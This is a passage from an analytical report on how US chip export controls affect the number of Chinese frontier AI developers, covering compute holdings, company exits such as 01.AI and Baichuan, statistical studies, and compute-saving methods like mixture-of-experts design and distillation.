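| Two of 40% and four of 5% | 3.0 | 2 | 2 |

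In the third row, the developer with 15% has 19,200 H100e, just short of the lower requirement, and a slightly larger total would be enough for it to qualify. If r rises to 50,000, only the most concentrated division gives any developer enough. This is a reason to expect fewer frontier developers as models grow, even without a policy of favouring large companies. When the pool of chips is too small for everyone, a country keeps some frontier developers only if at least one developer gets much more than an equal share.

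Scarce chips would tend to go to the companies with the most money, because they can outbid the rest. Suppliers and governments can also decide who gets chips. The US government did so when it approved ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, and Chinese chipmakers with more orders than chips have to decide which customers to supply first.

### Who has the chips

No Chinese developer publishes a full inventory of its chips, so the best public evidence on the platform companies (large internet companies that own data centres and also train models) is their spending. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) reports that Alibaba's investments rose to 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, from 86 billion the year before. Chan's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Alibaba's capital expenditure from July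 to September was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), up 60% from a year earlier.

Tencent's capital expenditure nearly tripled to 53 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, but this understates its spending on compute because it was also prepaying for chips it would rent. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan and would have been plus 16.9 billion without the prepayments, which therefore came to about 86 billion yuan ($13 billion). That is almost four times Moonshot's $3.5 billion funding round. Tencent went from 146.9 billion yuan of net cash in March to 13.7 billion of net debt at the end of September.

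These sums are much larger than what the platform companies spend on frontier models, because they also cover online shops, advertising systems, video feeds and cloud customers. A start-up that spends a twentieth as much as a platform company in total might spend a fifth as much on training. Still, a platform company can move chips from its other businesses to training within weeks, an option a start-up doesn't have.

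DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s for its own research before the first controls took effect. The cluster equals only about 3,150 H100e, well short of what a developer would need in 2026, but in early 2023 it gave DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, more computing power than most other Chinese start-ups could have bought at any price. The October 2022 rule made the chips more valuable, and no later entrant could build a similar cluster in the same way.

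DeepSeek's later supply is less clear. According to a leaked transcript that Cunningham examines, Liang told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham considers that ratio reasonable for serving users but thinks it takes eight to ten Huawei chips to match one GB300 in training. For pretraining, the 16,000 would then be worth only about 4,000 H100e. They could still do much of the work of serving DeepSeek's users, which would free its Nvidia chips for research.

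The table below lists the larger known holdings and the disputed Qingyang contract. The figures are from different dates, and none is a company's total.

| Developer | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle cluster in Southeast Asia, as expected for summer 2026 | 575,000 |
| Alibaba | Chips made by its own unit, T-Head, including those sold to others | 70,500 |
| Tencent | B200s rented in Japan | 34,000 |
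| Baidu | Chips made by its own unit, Kunlunxin, including those sold to others | 25,800 |
| Meituan | 50,000 Chinese accelerators used to train LongCat 2.0 | 17,000 |
| DeepSeek | 16,000 Huawei accelerators, at Liang's ratio | 9,200 |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer's A100s | 3,150 |
| Moonshot | B300s in Qingyang (disputed) | 590 |

ChinaTalk's figures for T-Head and Kunlunxin count every chip the two companies have shipped. The figure for Meituan is based on the assumption that the company used Huawei's older 910B or a similar chip, which Cunningham infers from the small memory Meituan described.

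The table leaves out most of what Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu use, so the effective number can't be calculated from it, but an upper limit can. If the Oracle cluster reached its expected size, ByteDance alone would have had about a third of the 1.7 million H100e of chips suited to training. The square of a third is a ninth, so the effective number could be at most about nine, even if a huge number of tiny developers shared the rest. Alibaba and Tencent also hold large shares, so a number closer to five or six seems more likely.

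Yet developers' shares of chips have been poor predictors of how their models rank. Moonshot leads other Chinese developers on most tests with far less money than ByteDance or Tencent. Either it had more chips than the public evidence suggests, or having more than r brings only modest gains. Both probably contributed to Moonshot's position in 2026, since it was renting many chips abroad.

### The rule of November 2026 as a test

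The restriction on remote access is the closest thing yet to a test of whether scarce chips reduce the number of developers. Within weeks, it removed or threatened to remove a large part of the compute available for training, at a time when China had several developers near the frontier.

Tencent gave the most detailed account of the likely damage. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that training would suffer. Tencent had been releasing a major version of its Hunyuan model about every two months: a preview of Hy3 in late April, the full Hy3 in July, a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the full Hy4 on 4 November. According to 卫夕指北, investors had expected Hy5 around the turn of the year. Lau said the next version might take longer. Tencent was also leaving some of its prepaid contracts and expected a partial refund.

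James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said that a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips could now serve users efficiently, and the company expected no immediate loss of cloud revenue. One would expect this from a rule that mainly affects large clusters. A company could therefore lose its ability to pretrain without any visible harm to its products, at least for some months.

Lau had a reason to stress the rule, because Tencent's quarterly revenue of 207.3 billion yuan was below analysts' expectations and its adjusted operating profit had fallen by 6%. But a company with weak results would hardly want to announce that its next model would be late unless it believed that was true.

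Alibaba was more guarded. It said it was still assessing the rule, which could affect some of its data-centre plans, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it might scale back its long-term expansion target, as Kok and colleagues report. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba also expected cloud growth to slow for a year before returning to its earlier pace in 2028, and planned to train its next model on Chinese chips. ByteDance said less in public, but the paused $480 million loan for chips in Malaysia suggests lenders saw a risk in data centres built for Chinese customers.

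Moonshot appears to have been more exposed than any of them. It got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, which played a vital part in training Kimi K3, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, as summarised in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips at a data centre in Indonesia in the week that BIS announced the rule.

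The prices in the Qingyang documents can be used to estimate roughly how much compute that deal rented. If Indonesian rates were close to American ones and the contract ran for the same length of time, $150 million would have rented about 2,700 B300s, or 6,100 H100e, which is nearly a third of an r of 20,000. At the Qingyang price, the same money would rent about 1,400 H100e. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because neither the length of the Indonesian contract nor the exact type of chip is public.

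Zhipu also delayed its next model because of the restrictions, according to reports that EconoTimes cites. One researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether. If many did leave, the chip shortage could lead to a shortage of experienced staff, which more chips would not quickly fix.

None of these early statements documents an actual exit, and none of the developers said it would stop pretraining. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and a model whose training was nearly complete in November could still be released on time. If the rule pushes developers out, the first clear sign would probably be a missed release in the spring or summer of 2027.

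Analysts mostly expect start-ups to suffer more than platform companies. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues that Chinese companies would compete for scarce computing power in China, where Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba had invested early in data centres and hardware. Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent computing power from these rivals. Ho said new chips would do little to ease the shortage quickly because China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was running at 98% of capacity and buyers like DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

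The arithmetic supports Ho. A hypothetical platform company with 100,000 H100e for training, 60% of it abroad, would keep 40,000 if it lost everything abroad. A start-up with 25,000, 80% of it abroad, would keep 5,000. At an r of 20,000, only the platform company would remain a frontier developer, even though it would have lost three times as much computing power.

Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research also expected independent labs to come under the most pressure, but for a different reason. EconoTimes reports that Sun pointed to Zhipu's and Moonshot's American customers, so the concern was at least as much about lost sales as lost chips. Sun thought DeepSeek might be better placed because it had worked on efficient design and already did some of its training on Huawei chips.

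Dependence on a rival is also less dangerous if the rival gains from the arrangement. Tencent's revenue from renting out chips grew by more than 30% between the second and third quarters. Lau said that WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work, had become the largest customer of almost every Chinese open-weight model, so Tencent would lose suppliers if the start-ups failed. Alibaba is a lead investor in Moonshot. Both companies have reasons to supply start-ups with enough chips to serve their models. They are much less certain to give up their best training chips as well, when their own next models are already late or in doubt.

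## Why some developers stopped training frontier models

01.AI, Baichuan and Skywork stopped pretraining large general-purpose models in 2025, when Chinese companies could still rent good chips abroad. If the controls led them to stop, it was probably by making chips more expensive.

### 01.AI

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion within eight months, according to Huxiu's *零一万物放弃基座模型预训练* (2026). The company then phased out pretraining. In an interview reprinted as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), Lee said the company had cancelled Yi-X-Large, a planned successor to its largest model, in May or June 2024. It worked instead on Yi-Lightning, a faster and cheaper model that came out that October.

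In mid-December 2024, 01.AI told its pretraining and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them. KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot* reports that the division behind Alibaba's Qwen models made offers to the pretraining staff, while Alibaba Cloud took over the infrastructure team. The two companies announced a joint laboratory on 2 January 2025. Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* reports that about 60 pretraining staff were involved. Lee denied that he had sold the teams and said 01.AI would keep pretraining models no larger than Yi-Lightning. By the end of March, it had stopped pretraining altogether and was building its products on DeepSeek's models.

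Lee's main explanation was money. He put the cost of training very large models at $200 million to $300 million a year for 5,000 or 10,000 chips. 01.AI's 2024 revenue was a little over 100 million yuan ($14 million), according to TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025). A year of training at that scale would therefore have cost roughly 14 to 21 times the company's revenue.

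Lee also said that Chinese companies faced limits on chips and raised far less money than similar American companies. At $2.50 an hour, a plausible American price for renting an H100 at the time, 5,000 to 10,000 chips would have cost roughly $110 million to $220 million a year, or 8 to 16 times 01.AI's revenue. The controls may have made the plan more expensive, but 01.AI could not have afforded it even with unrestricted access to chips at that price.

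It is unclear how many chips 01.AI had. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had stockpiled Nvidia chips when an American ban looked likely. But in January 2025, Lee told KrASIA that 01.AI owned no such chips and trained its models through cloud services. Both statements could be true if an affiliate or a cloud provider owned the stockpile. If 01.AI rented its chips, the controls would have affected it mainly through rental prices.

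Lee also gave a technical reason. He thought larger models were bringing diminishing returns, and guessed that going from 100,000 chips to a million might add only as much value as going to 300,000 should. This now looks like a poor reason to stop at Yi-Lightning's scale, because Moonshot has since trained a far larger model, Kimi K3, with much better results.

01.AI was also losing staff. Its former head of pretraining, Huang Wenhao, left in 2024, as did the heads of multimodal research and consumer productivity products. Some of these departures followed the cancellation of Yi-X-Large and may have resulted from it. Lee said that some departing staff wanted to pursue more ambitious research and that large companies had offered others enormous salaries. ByteDance reportedly planned to invest $7 billion in AI models in 2025, more than all the leading Chinese model start-ups combined had raised.

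DeepSeek's free models explain the end of 01.AI's withdrawal from frontier training better than its beginning. 01.AI reassigned its teams before DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, and announced the laboratory 18 days before R1 came out. But Lee said in January that no company should continue pretraining once its results were no better than those of open models, and R1 seems to have met that condition. Chinese chief executives began asking for DeepSeek's models in late January, and Lee's company made them its "primary bet", according to The Decoder. An earlier DeepSeek model, V2, may also have contributed to Lee's earlier decision to cancel Yi-X-Large, since it set off a price war in China at around the same time, in May 2024.

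01.AI stayed in business after it stopped training frontier models. Huxiu reports that a third of the company's desks were empty at the worst point, but that it earned 250 million yuan in 2025 and had signed orders worth more than 1.5 billion yuan by May 2026. *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a business that adapts open-weight models for companies, does half its work outside China and plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027. State-backed investors put hundreds of millions of yuan into it in October 2026, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026).

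### Baichuan and Skywork

Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, announced the company's turn to medicine in an open letter on its second anniversary, 10 April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) presents the change as a way to survive in a market that DeepSeek had transformed. Huxiu reports that Wang had long wanted to work in medicine and had spoken publicly about medical applications in 2024. *Only DeepSeek, Alibaba, and ByteDance Will Survive AI Competition in China* (Zhang, 2025) reports that several of Baichuan's co-founders had left by March 2025.

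Chips do not appear in these accounts, and there is some evidence that Baichuan still had a useful number of them. In early 2025 it released M1, a medical model pretrained from scratch on 20 trillion tokens. Training the 14-billion-parameter version would have taken about 1.7×10²⁴ operations, half as many as DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's efficiency, 2,000 H800s could have done that in about a month. Baichuan built its next medical model, M2, on Alibaba's Qwen. Baichuan could evidently pretrain a fairly large model shortly before it stopped, though it may not have had enough chips for a much larger one.

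Skywork's reasons are less clear, but its switch to DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models suggests that free models at least made it easier to stop training its own. All three companies stopped pretraining at a time when they could download a competitor's weights. A company that stopped in 2023 would have had much weaker models to use instead.

### Kai-Fu Lee's forecast

In March 2025 Lee predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would be the only Chinese developers to survive the shake-up that DeepSeek had started. He named xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the survivors in the United States, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025) reports. According to TechNode, he also said that investors in both countries were moving from expensive foundation models to applications.

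Lee had an interest in predicting that start-ups had no future in pretraining, since it would mean he had been right to leave. He also had ties to two of the three developers he expected to survive, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Liang and Li report in *China hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek, says 01.AI CEO Kai-Fu Lee* that 01.AI was now selling products built on DeepSeek, which Lee called the "core kernel" of a future operating system for AI. Alibaba had invested in 01.AI and had just hired much of its technical staff.

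When Osawa and Yang interviewed Lee in 2023 for *Chinese VC and AI Founder Predicts Shakeout in China's AI Sector*, 01.AI was still building its own models, and he already expected many developers to drop out. He therefore did not invent the prediction to justify leaving. Others also expected consolidation. TMTPost's *AI Enters 'System Battle' Phase, Pretraining to Become an Oligopoly* (2025) quotes Li Feifei, a vice president of Alibaba Cloud, as saying that only a handful of companies worldwide would keep pretraining at large scale because it cost so much. Alibaba Cloud expected to be one of those companies.

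By December 2026 the forecast looked wrong about who would train frontier models. Moonshot and Zhipu were still frontier developers, and MiniMax was a borderline case. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index when Moonshot released it in July, TMTPost reported. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa describes three newcomers from other parts of the technology industry and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash developing their own language models.

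Lee was also wrong about investors. By the time Lee spoke, Zhipu had already raised 4.8 billion yuan in 93 days, according to Zhang. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Huxiu reports that each became worth more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion). Moonshot stayed private and was valued at roughly 330 billion yuan in July. These companies could keep paying for training without large profits because investors were willing to fund them. 01.AI had raised outside money less often than the other AI tigers, according to Huxiu.

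Lee's forecast was more accurate if he meant that three companies would dominate the consumer market. Zhang cites figures from the consultancy Roland Berger showing that ByteDance's Doubao and DeepSeek each had about 36 million more monthly users than Kimi, the third most popular assistant. But a company can train an excellent model with few consumers, so that lead is weak evidence of how many developers there are. Lee also set no date, so his forecast could still come true if the loss of chips abroad forces Moonshot and Zhipu to stop training frontier models.

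### Similar exits in the United States and Germany

Several well-funded Western start-ups gave up frontier training in 2024, although no export control stopped them from buying chips.

Inflection, an American developer of a conversational assistant, had raised about $1.5 billion and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and the company turned to selling AI services to businesses. Inflection stopped training frontier models although its planned cluster would have met the lower estimate of what a Chinese frontier developer needs even in 2026.

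Adept, another American start-up, was building AI agents. It said in June 2024 that continuing to train its own foundation models would have required a lot of attention to fundraising. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and several colleagues. In August Google hired the two founders of Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional and historical characters, and Character.AI said it would make more use of other developers' models. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope for a national language model, changed its strategy in September. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said having a European language model was no longer enough to support a business.

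Lee's problems were therefore common among start-ups. Their costs were rising faster than their revenue, large companies were hiring away their best researchers, and Meta's Llama models gave start-ups a free alternative to pretraining. 01.AI cancelled Yi-X-Large after Inflection's exit and either before Adept's or at about the same time.

Start-ups outside China also gave up frontier training at a similar rate. Of ten prominent ones that were training language models in 2023 (the four above, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI), four had stopped frontier training by spring 2025, compared with two of China's six AI tigers. These numbers are too small to show that the rates were equal, and a different choice of start-ups would change them. But there is no sign here of an unusual wave of exits in China.

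This comparison cannot rule out an effect of the controls, because the two groups differed in other ways. With the same access to chips, Chinese start-ups might have stopped training frontier models less often than Western ones, because they had advantages such as cheaper engineers, local-government investors and a home market where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services.

Rising costs and export controls can also combine to make a developer stop. Suppose that training costs a start-up $110 million a year at American prices, and that the controls increase this by half, to $165 million. The controls would then force out only companies that can raise at least $110 million a year but less than $165 million, because those that can raise less would have to stop anyway and those that can raise more could continue. The size of the controls' effect therefore depends on how many companies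 are in that range, which is hard for anyone but the companies and their investors to know.

Funding may have depended on American policy. Investors could have been less willing to back a start-up that was unsure of getting chips. Separately from the chip controls, the US government proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI in August 2023 and put them into force on 2 January 2025. A founder who blamed a lack of money could therefore have been describing an indirect effect of either policy.

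### Whether the exits followed the rules

If scarce chips caused the exits, independent start-ups should stop training frontier models before platform companies do, and exits should become more common after the controls tighten. This could take a year or more, because developers can keep using chips they already have. If rising costs are enough to explain the exits, the companies with the least money should stop, in China and elsewhere, regardless of when the American rules took effect.

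The widening hypothesis predicts little about the exits of 2024 and 2025, when few developers could pretrain on Chinese chips. It predicts that exits will become rarer as the supply of Chinese chips grows, and that new developers will appear or old ones return. Meituan's training of LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips is early evidence for it. Neither 01.AI nor Baichuan is known to have resumed frontier training.

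| Date | Change in American controls | Exits in China | Exits elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 closed | None known | None among the ten |
| March 2024 | None | None known | Inflection |
| May to June 2024 | None | 01.AI cancels its largest model | Adept |
| August to September 2024 | None | None known | Character.AI, Aleph Alpha |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | Memory and foundry rules | 01.AI moves its teams to Alibaba | None among the ten |
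| April 2025 | H20 closed | Baichuan announces its turn to medicine | None among the ten |
| By August 2025 | H20 licences promised | Skywork has switched to others' models | Not compared |
| January 2026 | H200 licences | None known | Not compared |
| November 2026 | Large rentals abroad need a licence | None known so far | Not compared |

01.AI's cancellation of Yi-X-Large, seven or eight months after the H800 ban, best fits the hypothesis that export controls reduced the number of Chinese frontier developers. The delay is plausible for a company running short of good chips. But Adept stopped training frontier models at about the same time without facing a ban, and the Chinese price war also began then.

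The other apparent matches in timing are weaker. 01.AI moved its teams about two weeks after the December 2024 memory rule, but that rule did not cover finished Nvidia chips, and Lee had been discussing the change with Alibaba for months. Wang published his letter the day after the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, but Nvidia did not disclose this until 15 April, and Zhang had already described Baichuan's move into medicine in March.

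The period after April 2025 does not fit a simple version of the narrowing hypothesis well. Few training chips could legally enter China, but Skywork was the only further company known to leave, and it may have switched before the H20 ban. Three large companies joined the field in the same year. Zhipu also fits the hypothesis poorly. In January 2025 the United States put it on the Entity List, so it could receive almost no American technology without a licence. Zhipu faced the most direct restrictions of the six AI tigers, yet it raised more money, listed its shares and kept training frontier models.

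Developers in these years mostly faced expensive chips rather than a real shortage, so Zhipu's survival does not show that it would survive a shortage. On the evidence so far, the controls probably contributed a little to 01.AI's exit, and there is no good evidence that they caused Baichuan's or Skywork's. Without them, 01.AI might have continued for longer, but its revenue and Lee's view of the market make it doubtful that it would still be a frontier developer.

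### What statistical studies have measured

No published econometric study appears to have measured how the controls affected the number of Chinese frontier developers. The closest work deals with other outcomes or other restrictions.

In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used a difference-in-differences design to compare how 149 Chinese firms changed after being added to the Entity List with how similar unlisted firms changed over the same period. Their data ran from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, which measures whether a firm can meet its debts. They concluded that listing makes firms smaller but on average does not put them out of business.

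That result offers frontier developers limited reassurance, because the study would count a firm as a survivor even if it lost more than half its revenue and gave up pretraining, as long as it stayed solvent. 01.AI, for example, stopped training frontier models but stayed in business. The sample may also leave out the worst cases, because Albertson and colleagues required at least three years of data after listing, which excludes any firm that collapsed in its second year. Since the data end in 2024, the requirement also excludes firms listed after about 2022, including Zhipu. Most of the evidence therefore concerns firms that the US government listed before the first broad chip controls, in industries that may have little in common with AI.

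Albertson and colleagues also cite several papers that found Chinese firms spent more on research or filed more patents after American restrictions. One found that firms exposed to a 2007 rule on exports with military uses raised their research spending by roughly 50%. More research might help companies replace American chips, but these findings don't show that more companies could afford to pretrain a model.

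In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often programmers forked software projects, or copied them to use or change, around major American policy events. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States, a difference of about one fork per project every seven or eight weeks. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. They also found that Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that need less computing power.

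These are associations, and other events could have contributed, such as the release of a popular model at around the same time. Even if the controls caused the whole increase, more people could be working with open models while fewer companies pretrain them. When Baichuan replaced its own base model with Qwen, it became one more Chinese company adapting open models, and the number of lineages fell by one.

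A direct study of how the controls affected the number of developers would have very little data. Of the 15 Chinese companies that had their own large models at the end of 2024, three left the field in 2025, an exit rate of 20%. With so few cases, the underlying annual rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. Even if the controls had doubled the rate from 10% to 20%, one year of exits would probably be too little data to detect the change.

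## How developers with few chips have kept up

At the end of 2025, Zhipu was still within twelve months of the frontier, though it had a small fraction of Anthropic's compute. A developer with few chips can design models that need less computation, copy methods others have already tested, or train on a stronger model's answers. Each of these lowers r, the compute one developer needs, but they differ in how many developers they help.

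### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented example of efficient design. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks the experts for each token. Only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active at a time, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025).

Training compute depends on the active weights, so the usual rule of thumb for V3 gives 6 × 37 billion active weights × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3×10²⁴ operations. A model of the same size that used all its weights would have needed 18 times as many, but it would probably also have been better. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses every weight for every token, is a fairer comparison. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8×10²⁵ operations, more than 11 times V3's total. Yet V3 beat Llama 3.1 on benchmarks, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). Better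 data and training methods probably account for some of V3's advantage.

Mixture-of-experts models also have drawbacks. All 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's weights must stay in memory, and tokens have to move between chips because the experts are stored on different ones. This was a particular problem for DeepSeek because the links between H800 chips are slow. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the company's solution, a schedule called DualPipe in which chips compute on one batch of tokens while another is in transit. DeepSeek's engineers also had to stop the router from overloading a few experts while leaving others idle, so they lowered the scores of busy experts and raised those of underused ones.

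The second saving comes from compressed attention. To relate a new token to earlier ones, a model normally stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token in every layer. With V3's 128 attention heads, that would be 32,768 numbers per token per layer. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores 576 numbers from which the model can recover the keys and values. Over 61 layers at 16 bits per number, this comes to about 70 kilobytes per token, or 9 gigabytes for a conversation of 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses a simpler memory-saving method, needs about 66 gigabytes for a conversation of the same length.

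Compressed attention mainly lets each chip serve more users, so a developer short of chips can move some of them from serving to research. It also speeds up reinforcement learning, in which a model has to generate a huge number of practice answers. It does little to reduce the compute needed for pretraining.

V3's third saving was low-precision training. Most developers at the time trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory and can be multiplied twice as fast on an H800. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so rounding errors can build up and spoil a training run. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. Owners of older chips can't use this method. The A100, for example, does 8-bit arithmetic only on whole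 numbers, which is unsuitable for this kind of training.

Many developers can benefit from these methods because DeepSeek, which invented or refined them, published them in detail and released code for several in February 2025. The clearest case is Moonshot, which reused V3's design for Kimi K2. Implementing the methods still takes unusually good engineers. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces DeepSeek's skill partly to its parent company, High-Flyer, because high-frequency traders compete to cut tiny delays from their computers.

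### What the 2.788 million hours leave out

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800-hours to train V3, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Many commentators took this for the cost of developing the model. In written testimony to a House committee, Allen pointed out that the figure leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments and the cost of serving users. Allen also says it leaves out post-training, but DeepSeek's breakdown includes about 5,000 hours of that. The figure does not include the much larger effort that went into R1 a month later.

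If V3's final training run took the same share of development compute as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax, developing V3 would have taken about 12 to 23 million chip-hours, worth $25 million to $45 million. That is cheap by American standards. But a company also needs enough chips in one place to do the work, and those cost far more than the chip-hours used for a single model.

CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate, based on anonymous industry sources, that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s in early 2025, and that their servers were worth $1.63 billion. Together these chips equal about 27,600 H100 equivalents (H100e). At 80% use, the H100s and H800s alone would supply 140 million chip-hours a year, about 50 times what V3's training run used. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek was short of chips compared with OpenAI but not with most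 Chinese start-ups, and V3 is poor evidence that a company with only 2,000 chips could become a frontier developer.

### Copying what others have found

Epoch AI argues that a method for saving compute narrows the gap between developers only if it gives the developer with less compute a bigger benefit. If both use the same method, a tenfold difference in compute stays tenfold. Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute can invent better methods much faster than the leaders, because testing ideas takes compute and the leaders can pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

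But a follower does not have to match the leader's latest model. CSIS quotes Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in training grew 4.6-fold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. Suppose a developer wants to match what the leader could do a year ago. The leader then used 1/4.6 of the compute it uses now, and today's methods need only a third of that, so the follower needs 1/13.8, or about 7%. The same calculation for shorter lags gives:

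| Months behind the leader | Share of the leader's current compute needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 52% |
| 6 | 27% |
| 9 | 14% |
| 12 | 7% |

By this arithmetic, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about ten and a half months behind, just inside the twelve-month limit. The calculation is crude because it assumes that followers learn every new method immediately and use their compute as well as the leader does. Still, it suggests why several Chinese developers fall within a twelve-month limit but almost none fall within a three-month limit.

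Developers often learn quickly from those ahead of them. Epoch AI's examples include a small academic team that came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months using only sketchy public information. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers released their own within months. Knowing that something works saves a developer from using chips on approaches that fail.

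Copying has not removed the need for experiments, though. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on them than on final training runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that borrowed knowledge is not enough. But final runs take up a larger share of development compute at both companies than at OpenAI, especially at MiniMax. MiniMax may have lacked the money for more experiments, but it may also have been able to skip some because others had published the results.

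In their July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand gave further reasons why Chinese developers get more from their money. The developers have small research teams that concentrate on one main model, they serve far fewer customers, and they may buy training data later at a discount. Lambert relayed a Moonshot engineer's view that catching up is cheaper than advancing the frontier.

Copying probably helps more developers than any other way of saving compute. A late entrant can read DeepSeek's papers, study Moonshot's weights and hire people who have trained similar models. It still needs enough chips for its own pretraining and at least some experiments, so copying lowers r but doesn't bring it close to zero.

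### How much distillation saves

DeepSeek publicly demonstrated distillation in January 2025, with R1 as the teacher and Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 models as the students. It trained the Qwen models further on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

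| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. The smallest student model kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Epoch AI infers that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and by a factor of 100 or more on MATH. Neither figure is a good guide to general ability, since a developer can pick training examples that resemble one kind of test.

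Epoch AI tentatively concludes from indirect evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed for broader ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Olmo 3, an open American model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. OpenAI's small models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

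The student models in DeepSeek's demonstration had already been pretrained. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, about 4,500 times as many as DeepSeek added through distillation. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took roughly 3.5×10²⁴ operations, slightly more than pretraining V3. A company that wants to build its own models from scratch would still have to do that pretraining before distillation could help.

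Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less useful as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. A strong model's answers work well for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the student model imitates worked examples, and they can give the student a start in a new field. In reinforcement learning, the student improves by attempting tasks itself, often tens of millions of times, and a teacher's answers can't replace those attempts. Researchers have also found that the strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert says the best open collection of worked reasoning examples still comes from a fairly old Qwen model.

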